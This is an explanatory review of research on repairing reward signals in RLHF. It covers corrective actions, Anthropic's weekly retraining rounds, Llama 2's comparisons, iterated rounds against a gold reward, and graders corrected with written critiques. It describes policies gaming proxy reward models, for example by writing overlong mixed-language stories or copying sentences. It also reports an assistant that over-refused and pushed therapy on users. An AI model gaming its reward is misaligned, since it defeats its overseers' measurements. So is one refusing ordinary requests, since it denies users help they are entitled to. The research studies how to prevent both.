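Five volunteers also supplied 400 labels for a window-opening task, and the method again learned faster than PEBBLE. But the interface showed each clip's total reward above it, which gave the volunteers a strong hint. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation with simulated labels picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of trials, compared with 0% for PEBBLE after the same training.

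Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method works on robots because the starting rewards there lead the agent most of the way to the goal. A hand that moves towards the button will at least produce useful clips of a hand near a button, while an agent that stays at a sprinkler produces none.

A test by Cao and colleagues complicates this: they reversed the sign of the simple formula, so that it rewarded moving away, and still reached 100% success. The true reward in that task changes gradually with distance, so nearly any two clips show which direction is better, and the correction can learn to flip the sign of its input. The tomato task has no such gradual signal. The two papers' results are also not exactly comparable, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reimplemented the method with PPO and complete trajectories instead of SAC and short clips.

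### Correcting actions and leaving the reward alone

People can also correct an agent without touching the reward. In the method of Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, a person watches a short stretch of play, picks a moment and says which action would have been better. Like the Atari agent that learned from demonstrations, this one estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of each action, and a margin loss pushes the estimate for the person's action above the others:

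max over a of [ Q(s, a) + l(a) ] − Q(s, a_L)

Here a_L is the person's action, and l(a) is zero for that action and a fixed margin for all others. Suppose a driving agent estimates a value of 5 for accelerating and 2 for braking, the margin is 1, and the person says to brake. The loss is (5 + 1) − 2 = 4, and it reaches zero only when the estimate for braking is at least 1 higher than the estimate for accelerating.

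Training alternates between fitting these corrections and ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy reward. The reinforcement learning carries the effect of the corrections to earlier situations. The margin loss applies throughout, so the proxy reward cannot simply undo the corrections. On unlabelled steps, the agent treats the preferred action of a slightly older copy of itself as if a person had chosen it, which reduces the number of labels needed and makes training more stable.

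People or simulated labellers corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. On Seaquest, with the larger budget of simulated corrections, the agent scored 1,275 on average. Training on the proxy reward alone scored 707, and the agent that supplied the corrections scored 1,072. In most cases, combining the proxy reward with corrections also beat learning from the corrections alone. When half of the corrective actions were random, the agent could still do much better than its labeller.

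With fewer than 500 corrections from real people, the Seaquest agent rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 when trained with the simulated labeller. Ibarz and colleagues' agent had failed to learn the value of rescuing divers from preference labels, whereas a person can use a correction to direct the agent to a diver. On a simulated motorway, human corrections taught the car to overtake at speed, which it never did with the proxy reward alone, but it still crashed in 22% of test episodes.

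To give a corrective action, a person must know a better move. Jiang and colleagues tested only tasks with a short list of possible actions, so their method would need changes to handle the continuous insulin doses and vehicle controls in PBRR's tests. It also leaves the faulty reward unchanged, so a new agent trained on that reward would repeat the old mistakes unless it also received the stored corrections. A repaired reward can at least be given to another agent without them.

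## Chat assistants retrained on fresh comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of a chat assistant have no faulty formula to correct, and the reward model has to learn everything from comparisons. The assistant starts as a pretrained language model that can already write sensible answers, so people can make useful comparisons from the first day, unlike the annotators who had to compare robots' twitching movements. As training improves the answers, though, the early comparisons describe answers that the assistant no longer gives.

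### Anthropic's weekly rounds, 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic retrained roughly once a week on new human comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In separate "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two.

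The comparisons fall into three groups, according to how the models produced the answers.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The initial model's best answer out of several (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with RLHF and updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

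Anthropic collected the third group because its reward models became less reliable as answers improved. When Bai and colleagues tested a reward model only on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, and the training data contained few very good answers. New comparisons can fix only the shortage of very good answers.

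The same weakness appeared in a second experiment, in which the team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used to train the policy gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Two reward models trained on similar data can share errors, so this test probably understates the problem.

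The remedy, which Bai and colleagues called iterated online RLHF, repeats three steps:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current reward model, and let crowdworkers compare its answers.
2. Add these comparisons to all the earlier ones, and train a new reward model.
3. Train a new policy on the new reward model.

The reward model stays fixed while a policy trains, so corrections arrive between training runs, whereas in the Atari experiments they arrived during training. RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, and the reward model learns little from a comparison of two near-identical answers. Anthropic therefore gave the crowdworkers several policies at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

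The new comparisons filled the gap at the top of the score range. The final reward model scored answers in the second group higher than those in the first, and answers in the third higher still. The later groups were also harder to judge, and the model predicted people's choices correctly in 74% of test pairs from the first group, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

### What the weekly rounds couldn't correct

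Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the assistant too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

The way the red-teaming data was collected made this worse. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer and the conversation continued from it, so the data showed a lot of bad behaviour and very little good behaviour after the first turn. The reward model learned what an assistant should avoid and gave flat refusals high scores, but it didn't learn what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it.

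The weekly rounds included no red-teaming comparisons, so they could not correct this. The team partly fixed it by using more helpfulness prompts during training, and planned to ask people to choose the best answer to a harmful request instead of the worst. Fresh labels would not have helped without that change.

### A comparison at equal size

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the iterated assistant to earlier ones that Anthropic had trained without the third group of comparisons. The iterated assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so that result alone is weak evidence that the third group helped. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and only helpfulness data. One policy's reward model learned from the 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, and the other's learned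 from the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of the three groups. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

This is good evidence because it used real people and a large model and held the number of labels fixed. But only a third of the mixture came from policies trained with RLHF. Another third came from picking the best of several answers by the initial model, which needs a reward model but no reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons of better answers are more useful, but not how much of the gain came from labelling the trained policy's answers. Another run without the online data would have shown this. Bai and colleagues also warn that their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may simply have been more accurate.

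The rounds didn't eliminate overoptimisation either. For the final online policies, the reward model still predicted a much larger improvement than crowdworkers reported. Part of this gap arose because, during training, the reward model scored single answers to conversations that other models had written, whereas crowdworkers talked to the new policy from start to finish. When the team ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, much of the gap disappeared, but not all of it.

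### Llama 2 and 1.4 million comparisons

Meta used a similar cycle for Llama 2-Chat, the assistant it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic's 162,000. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and chose one. They also recorded whether it was significantly, somewhat, slightly or negligibly better.

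That last answer supplies the information about strength that the comparisons in Seaquest lacked. Meta put the strength of the preference into the loss:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the margin m is larger for clearer preferences. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 with m = 0 and 0.69 with m = 1, so training with the larger margin pushes the two scores further apart. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear winner. Meta trained a separate reward model for safety.

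Meta collected new comparisons every week. Before training each new version of the assistant, it gathered comparisons of the latest versions' answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has seen. There were five versions. Up to the fourth, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the assistant to imitate it. After that, Meta added PPO.

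Meta found that old data was worth keeping. Its third version learned only from answers the second had written, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added back the best answers from all earlier versions for the policy to imitate. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures. Meta also kept its old comparisons for the reward model. It kept public comparisons of other models' answers too, hoping they would make the reward model harder to exploit.

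To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored its assistant with a separate reward model, trained on a range of public comparisons, and saw no sign that the scores were diverging from those of its own reward models. The team suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. This is plausible, but Meta reports no version trained without fresh comparisons, and each round also added data. The reward models were still gaining accuracy from additional labels when the project ended, so the number of comparisons could explain much of the progress.

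With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of cases. Human evaluators were less favorable, giving the 70-billion-parameter version 36% wins and 31.5% ties against ChatGPT.

In each labelling round, Meta had annotators compare answers from the new version of its assistant with answers from the previous one, an inexpensive practice worth copying. The labels trained the next reward model and also showed whether the assistant had become worse, which the team could not have learned from the reward model's scores.

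### What developers have published since

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their alignment data, describes in some detail how Meta used its comparisons to train Llama 2's reward models, but found no corresponding information in the follow-up work. This gap concerns one line of models, and a developer who publishes less may still be collecting just as many labels. Wolf and colleagues write that industry has widely adopted iterated RLHF, but the three papers they cite for this date from 2019 to 2022. The schedules and label counts from Anthropic and Meta therefore show how those two companies worked in 2022 and 2023, but are a poor guide to what laboratories do in 2026.

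*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), another survey, calls repeated rounds of retraining effective but expensive and time-consuming, since every round needs new answers, new human labels, a new reward model and more policy training.

### Could one offline round be enough?

A KL penalty might make much of this work unnecessary by keeping the assistant close enough to its starting point for the first reward model to stay accurate. The 2017 Pong agents had neither this penalty nor a competent starting policy, so their failure may be a poor guide to chat assistants. A large reward model may also generalise well to unlabelled answers.

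The main evidence for this comes from summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reported that OpenAI had moved "entirely to the offline setting". Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback reached about 65% after an adjustment for summary length. All the policies trained with feedback had a KL penalty, partly to stop them from writing summaries too different from those the reward model was trained on.

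But "offline" had an unusual meaning in that project. The team alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining its models on everything collected so far, and the batches included summaries by the current policy. That is iterated RLHF with long gaps between rounds, and *RLHF Deciphered* lists it as such. The success of Stiennon and colleagues shows that labels need not arrive while a policy is training, but not that labels from the starting policy alone are enough. Anthropic and Meta also trained policies without adding labels mid-run. Compared with OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the team also used larger models and supervised its labellers much more closely, so the change of schedule can't explain all of the improvement.

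### What a penalty can replace

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy but not the true reward, which suggests that it cannot replace new labels. The penalty affects how far the policy moves along the curve of true reward, while a better reward model can raise the curve itself. Stopping early with a strong penalty avoids the fall in true reward, but also gives up any better answers at greater distances.

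Still, stopping early may be all that some developers need. Anthropic's experiments don't rule this out, because their KL penalty was tiny. The coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 0.1-point advantage raises the chance that someone prefers an answer from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A stronger one might have narrowed the gap between fresh and old comparisons, but they didn't test that.

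*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) varied the strength of the KL penalty. Its method retrains the reward model several times as the policy changes, giving more weight to existing comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. After each update, it also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which effectively weakens the penalty. To test whether this weakening explained the improvement, the experimenters tuned the penalty in ordinary PPO. The gold score rose, but it did not reach that of the full method, either at a given distance or at its best. This result supports updating the reward model, but it is weaker support for paying people to label more answers, because the method's improvement comes from existing comparisons.

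The evidence on model size also only partly supports the objection. Anthropic's larger reward models were harder to exploit, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. But a larger policy did not noticeably delay overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit comes from a larger reward model.

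### A direct test with people

OpenAI had already compared offline and online label collection, using human labellers and a KL penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the offline setup, people judged only answers from the original language model. In the online setup, they kept judging answers while the policy trained.

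Labellers picked the best of four answers, which saves reading time because they read the prompt only once. The reward model trained on an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person picks answer b is

exp r(b) / [exp r(1) + exp r(2) + exp r(3) + exp r(4)]

For the online version, the team set a target for the number of labels that should exist before training episode n:

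l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

N₀ is the number of labels at the start and N is the number at the end. Three-quarters of the later labels arrive in the first half of training, so the schedule is front-loaded like the one for Atari. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The system retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit, each time from its starting point and on all the labels so far. Unlike with the assistants from Anthropic and Meta, the policy's reward changed during a single run.

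Fresh labels made no clear difference on two style tasks, in which the policy had to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful tone or with vivid physical description. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline versions split people's votes 50–50 on tone and 52–48 on description. Quadrupling the offline labels to 20,000 didn't help much either. Language models can learn to recognise a cheerful sentence from very few examples, so the first reward model was probably already good enough.

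The result was different for summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the version trained with online data 71% of the time, and the team noticed that the offline version often got facts wrong. A KL penalty did not make up for the missing labels on this task. The obvious explanation is that a reward model needs to be trained on many kinds of inaccurate summary before it can penalise them, and the original model's samples contain only some of those kinds.

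The online version's 71% result could partly reflect a better fit to the labellers' habits, because the people who judged the final summaries came from the same labelling service as those whose choices trained the reward model. When labellers picked the best of four summaries, they agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and chance agreement would be 25%. The trained policies also mostly copied whole sentences from the post, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

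Even so, a direct test on two kinds of task is more informative than one system's success. It suggests that one offline round can be enough when the starting model has already learned the quality people want and its early answers vary in that quality. It gives little reason to expect that one round would be enough for factual accuracy.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap. "Online" here means that the policy learns from its own new answers, not that people label them. The result is a good reason to let the policy generate its own training samples, but it doesn't show how often the reward model needs new human judgments.

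### Four rounds with a known gold reward

Wolf and colleagues studied how overoptimisation changes over several rounds. To measure it, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold reward, in place of human judgement. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of data and tools for simulating RLHF.

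In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model chose the better one. The team trained a new proxy reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy to maximize the proxy's reward for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and gold models. They ran four rounds per method and repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

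When all comparisons were pooled and the policy was restarted each round, the gap between proxy and gold scores shrank over successive rounds, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. The improvements became small after about the third round.

How well the rounds worked depended on which comparisons the team kept, which reward models it used and where it restarted the policy. Wolf and colleagues plot the gold scores and describe their signs and ranges. A reward's zero point is arbitrary, so the signs are useful only for comparing runs. KL divergence is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

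| Round and method | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Round 1, beyond about 200 nats | Falls below zero |
| Round 4, policy restarted, latest comparisons only | Stays positive, even far from the start |
| Round 4, policy restarted, equal sample from every round | Slightly better than latest only |
| Round 4, policy restarted, all comparisons pooled | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |
| Rounds 3 and 4, training continued from the latest policy | Average never above zero |

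### Which comparisons to keep

Pooling all the comparisons worked best, but by round four the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the first reward model had only 1,000. Gao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons for different models, and only the pooled model had more than that. Some of the benefit of pooling could therefore come from having enough data, and Wolf and colleagues also connect it to the size of the training set. They did not report a run with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, which would have shown how much the freshness of the labels contributed.

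The runs that used only the latest comparisons are more useful for that purpose. Each reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons, and the policy restarted from the same place each time. Only the policy that had written the answers changed, yet the collapse beyond 200 nats disappeared. This agrees with Anthropic's experiment at equal size, and here all the newer comparisons came from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. This was the only setting with four seeds instead of eight, because the team ran short of computing time.

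Older comparisons remained useful too. With the total number of comparisons held constant, an equal sample from every round worked slightly better than the latest 1,000 alone. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample brought only a modest further gain. These results are evidence against discarding the oldest labels for a language model, as the 2017 Atari system did. Older labels may stay useful partly because the policy restarts from the same point in every round. It will then write answers like those in the first batch again, and the reward model must still judge them correctly.

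### Which reward models to combine

Pooling makes each reward model slower to train than the last. Wolf and colleagues tried to carry information forward in the reward models instead, in three ways:

- Average the scores of all the reward models trained so far.
- Use the lowest of their scores.
- Average their parameters to make a single reward model.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters was not significantly better than using only the newest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a great deal, and by round four they performed almost as well as pooling the data. Both methods run every old reward model during policy training, so the computation they need also grows with each round.

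The earlier ensembles trained five reward models on the same comparisons. Here each model was trained on answers from a different policy, and the first was trained on nothing like the latest policy's answers. Giving the first model equal weight means relying on its scores where they are unreliable. Larger models may be less affected because they generalise further, though results from two sizes are weak evidence.

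### Where to restart the policy

The third choice was the starting point for each round of policy training. Restarting from the original policy throws away everything the last round learned, good and bad. Continuing from the latest policy keeps all of it. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that mixes the parameters of the two:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · latest policy

With η = 0 the policy goes back to where the previous round began, and with η = 1 it continues from where that round ended.

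Restarting policy training each round was the most robust approach. When training continued from the latest policy, overoptimisation from early rounds carried over, and the policy didn't recover after it overoptimised again in round two. Runs that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted each time improved in every round, so the continued policy was too badly damaged for better reward models to fix. One reason is that long training makes a policy's answers less varied. The policy then rarely writes the kind of answer that the corrected reward model prefers, so reinforcement learning has few such answers to reinforce.

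The compromise improved steadily and did better with the larger reward models, but it did not catch up with restarting within four rounds and could not repair the worst-affected seeds. Wolf and colleagues think it might match or overtake restarting with more rounds, since restarting limits how far a policy can improve. Anthropic trained a new policy in each round, and Meta's *Llama 2* describes each new version as starting from the base model, so both companies had adopted much the same practice before anyone measured its effect.

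### What four rounds left uncorrected

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every design. Average scores understated it, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full spread of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both to have the same mean and variance and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two sets of numbers:

MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(p, g)

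p and p′ are two different proxy scores, g and g′ are two different gold scores, and k is close to 1 for similar numbers and close to 0 for distant ones. If the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel on average. The discrepancy fell at first as the policy trained, then rose at high KL divergence in every round, most sharply in the first.

A rising discrepancy is a reliable warning, but a low one doesn't prove that the proxy ranks answers correctly. The measure compares the overall spread of scores and ignores which answer got which score. A proxy that gave the same scores as the gold model, but swapped those of the best and worst answers, would have the same spread.

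There is also no guarantee that further rounds would finish the job. Wolf and colleagues relate iterated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they will meet next. A reward model with parameters φ\* is performatively stable if

φ\* = the φ that minimises the average loss on data from D(φ\*)

where D(φ\*) is the distribution of prompts and answers when the policy has been optimised for φ\*. In plain terms, retraining the reward model on the answers it has encouraged gives the same reward model back. Repeated rounds approach such a point at a steady rate if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only a little. PPO generally breaks the last condition, because a slight change in reward can lead to a very different policy.

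A stable reward model could also be wrong, like the one in the invented Pong game once the rally repeats perfectly. Stability means only that the current policy's answers reveal no further errors. The reward model could still misjudge better answers that the policy never gives.

### Small models and tireless labellers

The KL penalty in these experiments was even weaker than Anthropic's. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so at 200 nats it subtracted 0.02 points of reward, far too little to hold the policy back. The policy that collapsed in round one was therefore nearly unrestrained, and a strong penalty might keep a policy from drifting far enough to collapse. However, pooled comparisons already had an advantage from 50 nats, and Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100, so the ranges overlap, although distances measured on such different models are only roughly comparable.

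A 410-million-parameter policy may also be too small to find the subtler errors in a reward model. Wolf and colleagues justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly changed the shape of the curve, but that finding came from a single round. Aouad and colleagues worked closer to the scale of real assistants, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but they did not run repeated rounds.

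The simulated labels don't reflect how an assistant's answers become harder for people to tell apart as it improves. Anthropic's reward model was least accurate on the newest comparisons, and *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed less often on similar answers. The 7-billion-parameter gold model uses the same standard in round four as in round one, however close the two answers are. With human labels, the gains might fade before the third round, or after it if each round adds far more than 1,000 comparisons, as Meta's did.

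Restarting also takes little computing at this scale. All four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, so discarding a policy wasted less than a day of computing. Restarting a large assistant means repeating all of its reinforcement learning in every round. Developers at that scale have the most to gain from a compromise like the parameter mixture, but the evidence for it so far comes from a policy less than a hundredth the size of Anthropic's.

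## Written expert feedback in place of comparisons, 2026

A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not why. This was good enough for Bai and colleagues, whose crowdworkers compared new chat answers every week. But collecting only comparisons wastes experts' work when few people can judge the task well and each judgment takes a long time, as with a research plan. An expert who has read the plan closely could also write down what is wrong with it.

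A numerical score also omits the reasons for a judgement. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that a correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8. They trained the policy directly on written remarks, without a reward model. Abadal Lloret (2024) also did this in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* and matched PPO on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

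In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Christine Ye, an Anthropic fellow at Stanford, and Joe Benton of Anthropic kept the reward model and used critiques to correct it. In their experiments, a policy trains on scores from a weak language model, the grader. In the basic method, they train the policy until an expert's scores for its work start to fall, collect new critiques of that work from the expert, update the grader and resume training.

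A stronger language model wrote the critiques and gave the scores in place of human experts, because the experiments needed far more judgments than people could reasonably supply.

### Short stories and research plans

The first policy, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, learned to write 1,000-word short stories. Each of its 500 training prompts suggested a topic of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, with instructions to demand logical coherence and mark down clichés and explicit philosophising.

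The second policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its task was to read a proposal for AI alignment research and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Training used about 300 proposals. The plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further decisions, and the experiment had to take about a week. Here the expert was Claude Opus 4.5.

In both tasks, the grader started as a copy of the policy's own model. An expert sample is one story or plan that the expert has assessed, usually with a detailed critique followed by a score from 0 to 100.

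For each prompt, the policy, Qwen, wrote eight stories, and training made the stories that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A story's advantage is its score relative to that average. Training had no KL penalty, so only the grader's accuracy protected against overoptimisation.

### How much of the possible improvement?

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert samples and raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They used these gains as the maximum and measured every other method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

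PGR = (score reached − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

A method that raises the story score by 14 points recovers about 36% of the 39-point gap. For plans, the same increase would recover 78% of the gap.

Further training made the policies' answers lose their variety, so Ye and Benton stopped the runs by hand when they judged that the loss had gone too far. A PGR of 100% therefore means that a method matched the expert-trained run at the point where it was stopped, which is not a true upper limit on performance.

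Training on the uncorrected grader, which had the same instructions as the expert, recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). In both cases the policy overoptimised within a few hundred steps. These baseline figures are generous because they come from the last checkpoint before the expert's score fell, which someone without an expert couldn't identify.

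Ye and Benton also tried using written feedback to improve the policy's task prompt without changing the policy's parameters. This recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

### Rewriting the grader's instructions

The easiest way to correct a grader that follows written instructions is to change its prompt. In the main version of this method, the expert model reviewed ten of the policy's outputs, along with the expert's and the grader's assessments of each, and wrote a rubric, a detailed list of criteria with instructions for adding up the points. The system generated several rubrics this way (20 for stories, 10 for plans), measured how well the grader's scores under each rubric agreed with the expert's, and averaged the grader's scores under the best three.

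Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories with about 3,000 expert samples over four rounds, roughly one-fiftieth as many as training on expert scores alone. For plans, rubrics also recovered about 35%, with one-thirtieth as many samples as expert training, but the uncorrected grader recovered 39%. Haiku was already a much better grader than Qwen, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading instructions.

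Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. In the story task, scores under later rubrics were often close to the top of the scale, even after the expert had assessed the policy's latest work. If all eight stories for a prompt score about 95, the policy has almost nothing to learn from the differences. Ye and Benton think that once a policy has trained against a grader, changes to the grader's prompt have less and less effect on the grader's judgment.

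*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) addresses scores that no longer distinguish between answers by making the tasks harder. A language model compares pairs of the policy's answers to find prompts that no longer challenge the policy, then rewrites those prompts. On three instruction-following benchmarks, this method had a higher average score than adapting the rubrics to the policy.

Showing the grader five complete expert assessments instead of a rubric mostly failed. The grader agreed well with the expert at first under some of these prompts, but the policy exploited them sooner. A variation with separate examples for each story topic did reach about 35%, using around 5,000 expert samples, but it did not help with research plans.

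### What it costs to know when to stop

The system used very few of the 3,000 samples to teach the grader directly. A rubric needs only ten, but choosing among the 20 rubrics for stories required a validation set of 800 expert assessments, 16 for each of 50 prompts. The system also requested 100 assessments after every 50 training steps to check whether the expert's score had fallen. Ye and Benton report that they used most of the samples to choose graders and track overoptimisation. The system kept all these samples for later use, which partly made up for the number it needed.

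In the story task, each training step produces 64 stories. Having the expert score every story therefore costs 64 samples per step, while the regular checks cost 2. For runs of equal length, checking this often would limit the saving to a factor of 32 even if the grader needed no other expert help. (The method saved more than this overall because its runs were shorter.)

Smaller checks would miss small declines. The expert's scores for the same story vary by 4 to 5 points between assessments, and the stories differ in quality. If the scores in a check have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two checks of 100 stories has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 25 stories per check, the standard error is 2.8 points, nearly as large as the uncorrected grader's total gain.

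Ye and Benton accepted this cost because they found, as Wolf and colleagues had, that overoptimisation was difficult to undo once it had happened.

A simple program could detect some failures without an expert. In one story run, the expert's score dropped sharply at step 700 because the outputs had become extremely long and switched between languages. An expert's judgment is still necessary when the stories look normal but have become worse.

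### Choosing which stories to critique

On some robot tasks, agents learned faster when people labelled the clips on which the reward models disagreed. Ye and Benton tried three ways of choosing the stories for the grader's prompt, each from a pool of about 100:

- Pick them at random.
- Pick the stories whose scores vary most when the grader assesses them ten times.
- Pick the stories on which the expert and the grader disagree most about the advantage.

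None of these rules for choosing stories consistently gave better agreement with the expert, either at the start or after the policy had trained against a grader. Agreement varied more between two prompts written from the same stories than between the averages for different rules. A prompt has room for only five or ten complete assessments, and chance differences in how the model words its rubric seem to matter more than which ten stories it was given. Generating many rubrics and testing them therefore made more sense than choosing the stories carefully.

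Picking by disagreement also doesn't reduce the number of expert samples needed, because the expert must first assess the whole pool. The experiment did not cover fine-tuning, where the grader learns from thousands of stories and how they are picked could matter more.

### Fine-tuning the grader on critiques

Fine-tuning changes the grader's parameters instead of its instructions. The grader learns to write the expert's entire assessment, starting with the critique, then the reasoning about the score, then the score. It first trains on a large batch of assessments of the untrained policy's work. After a fixed number of steps, the expert assesses new work by the current policy, the grader trains on these assessments, and the policy continues training from where it was.

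Ye and Benton tested three budgets for stories and two for plans.

| Task and budget | First batch | Each later batch | Steps between batches | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

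For stories, full recovery reportedly took 3 times fewer expert samples than direct expert training, and 80% recovery took up to 20 times fewer. These ratios are consistent with three later batches, which would bring the heavy budget to 50,000 samples and the ultra-light budget to 7,500. For plans, full recovery took 10 times fewer samples.

Training made nine passes over the data on the ultra-light budget and three on the other story budgets, so repetition may have made up for some of the missing samples. The lighter budgets fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton used the same training settings throughout for a fair comparison, and they think tuning them might have prevented the instability.

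The first batch has to be large because a little fine-tuning makes the story grader worse. Its agreement with the expert fell below the original model's and recovered only after more samples and several passes. A developer with 200 critiques should therefore probably put some of them in a prompt, while one with several thousand can fine-tune.

Fine-tuned graders stayed reliable enough for the policy to train between updates without regular checks. This removed the largest expense of the prompt method, though a developer would still need a way to detect the later instability.

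### Did the fresh critiques matter?

Ye and Benton tested whether a grader trained on 20,000 critiques would do just as well without updates. They saved the story grader from each round and used each one, unchanged, to train a new policy from scratch. The graders from the second and third rounds could recover the full gap, but the one trained only on the untrained policy's stories could not.

The later graders had also seen more data, 50% more by the second round. But all the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the untrained policy's. The later graders did better only on stories the new policy wrote after several hundred training steps, when its writing had changed. More data of the same kind would probably have helped on the early stories too, so the result suggests that the fresh critiques helped because they covered what the policy writes later in training.

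It also shows that a corrected grader can be reused, at least for a policy that starts from the same model. The frozen Atari reward models had often failed when reused.

The evidence from research plans is weaker. Haiku recovered the whole gap, but extra rounds of fine-tuning often did little to increase the grader's agreement with the expert. Overoptimisation was also more sudden with plans than with stories. Most of the benefit for Haiku may have come from the first batch of critiques, but there was no comparable test with new policies to check this.

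### Why scores alone were not enough

To see whether the written critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story grader to predict the expert's score directly, using as much data as in the heavy setting but no critiques. The policy overoptimised against this grader within 200 steps of every update, whereas the critique-trained grader in the heavy setting lasted 800 steps between updates.

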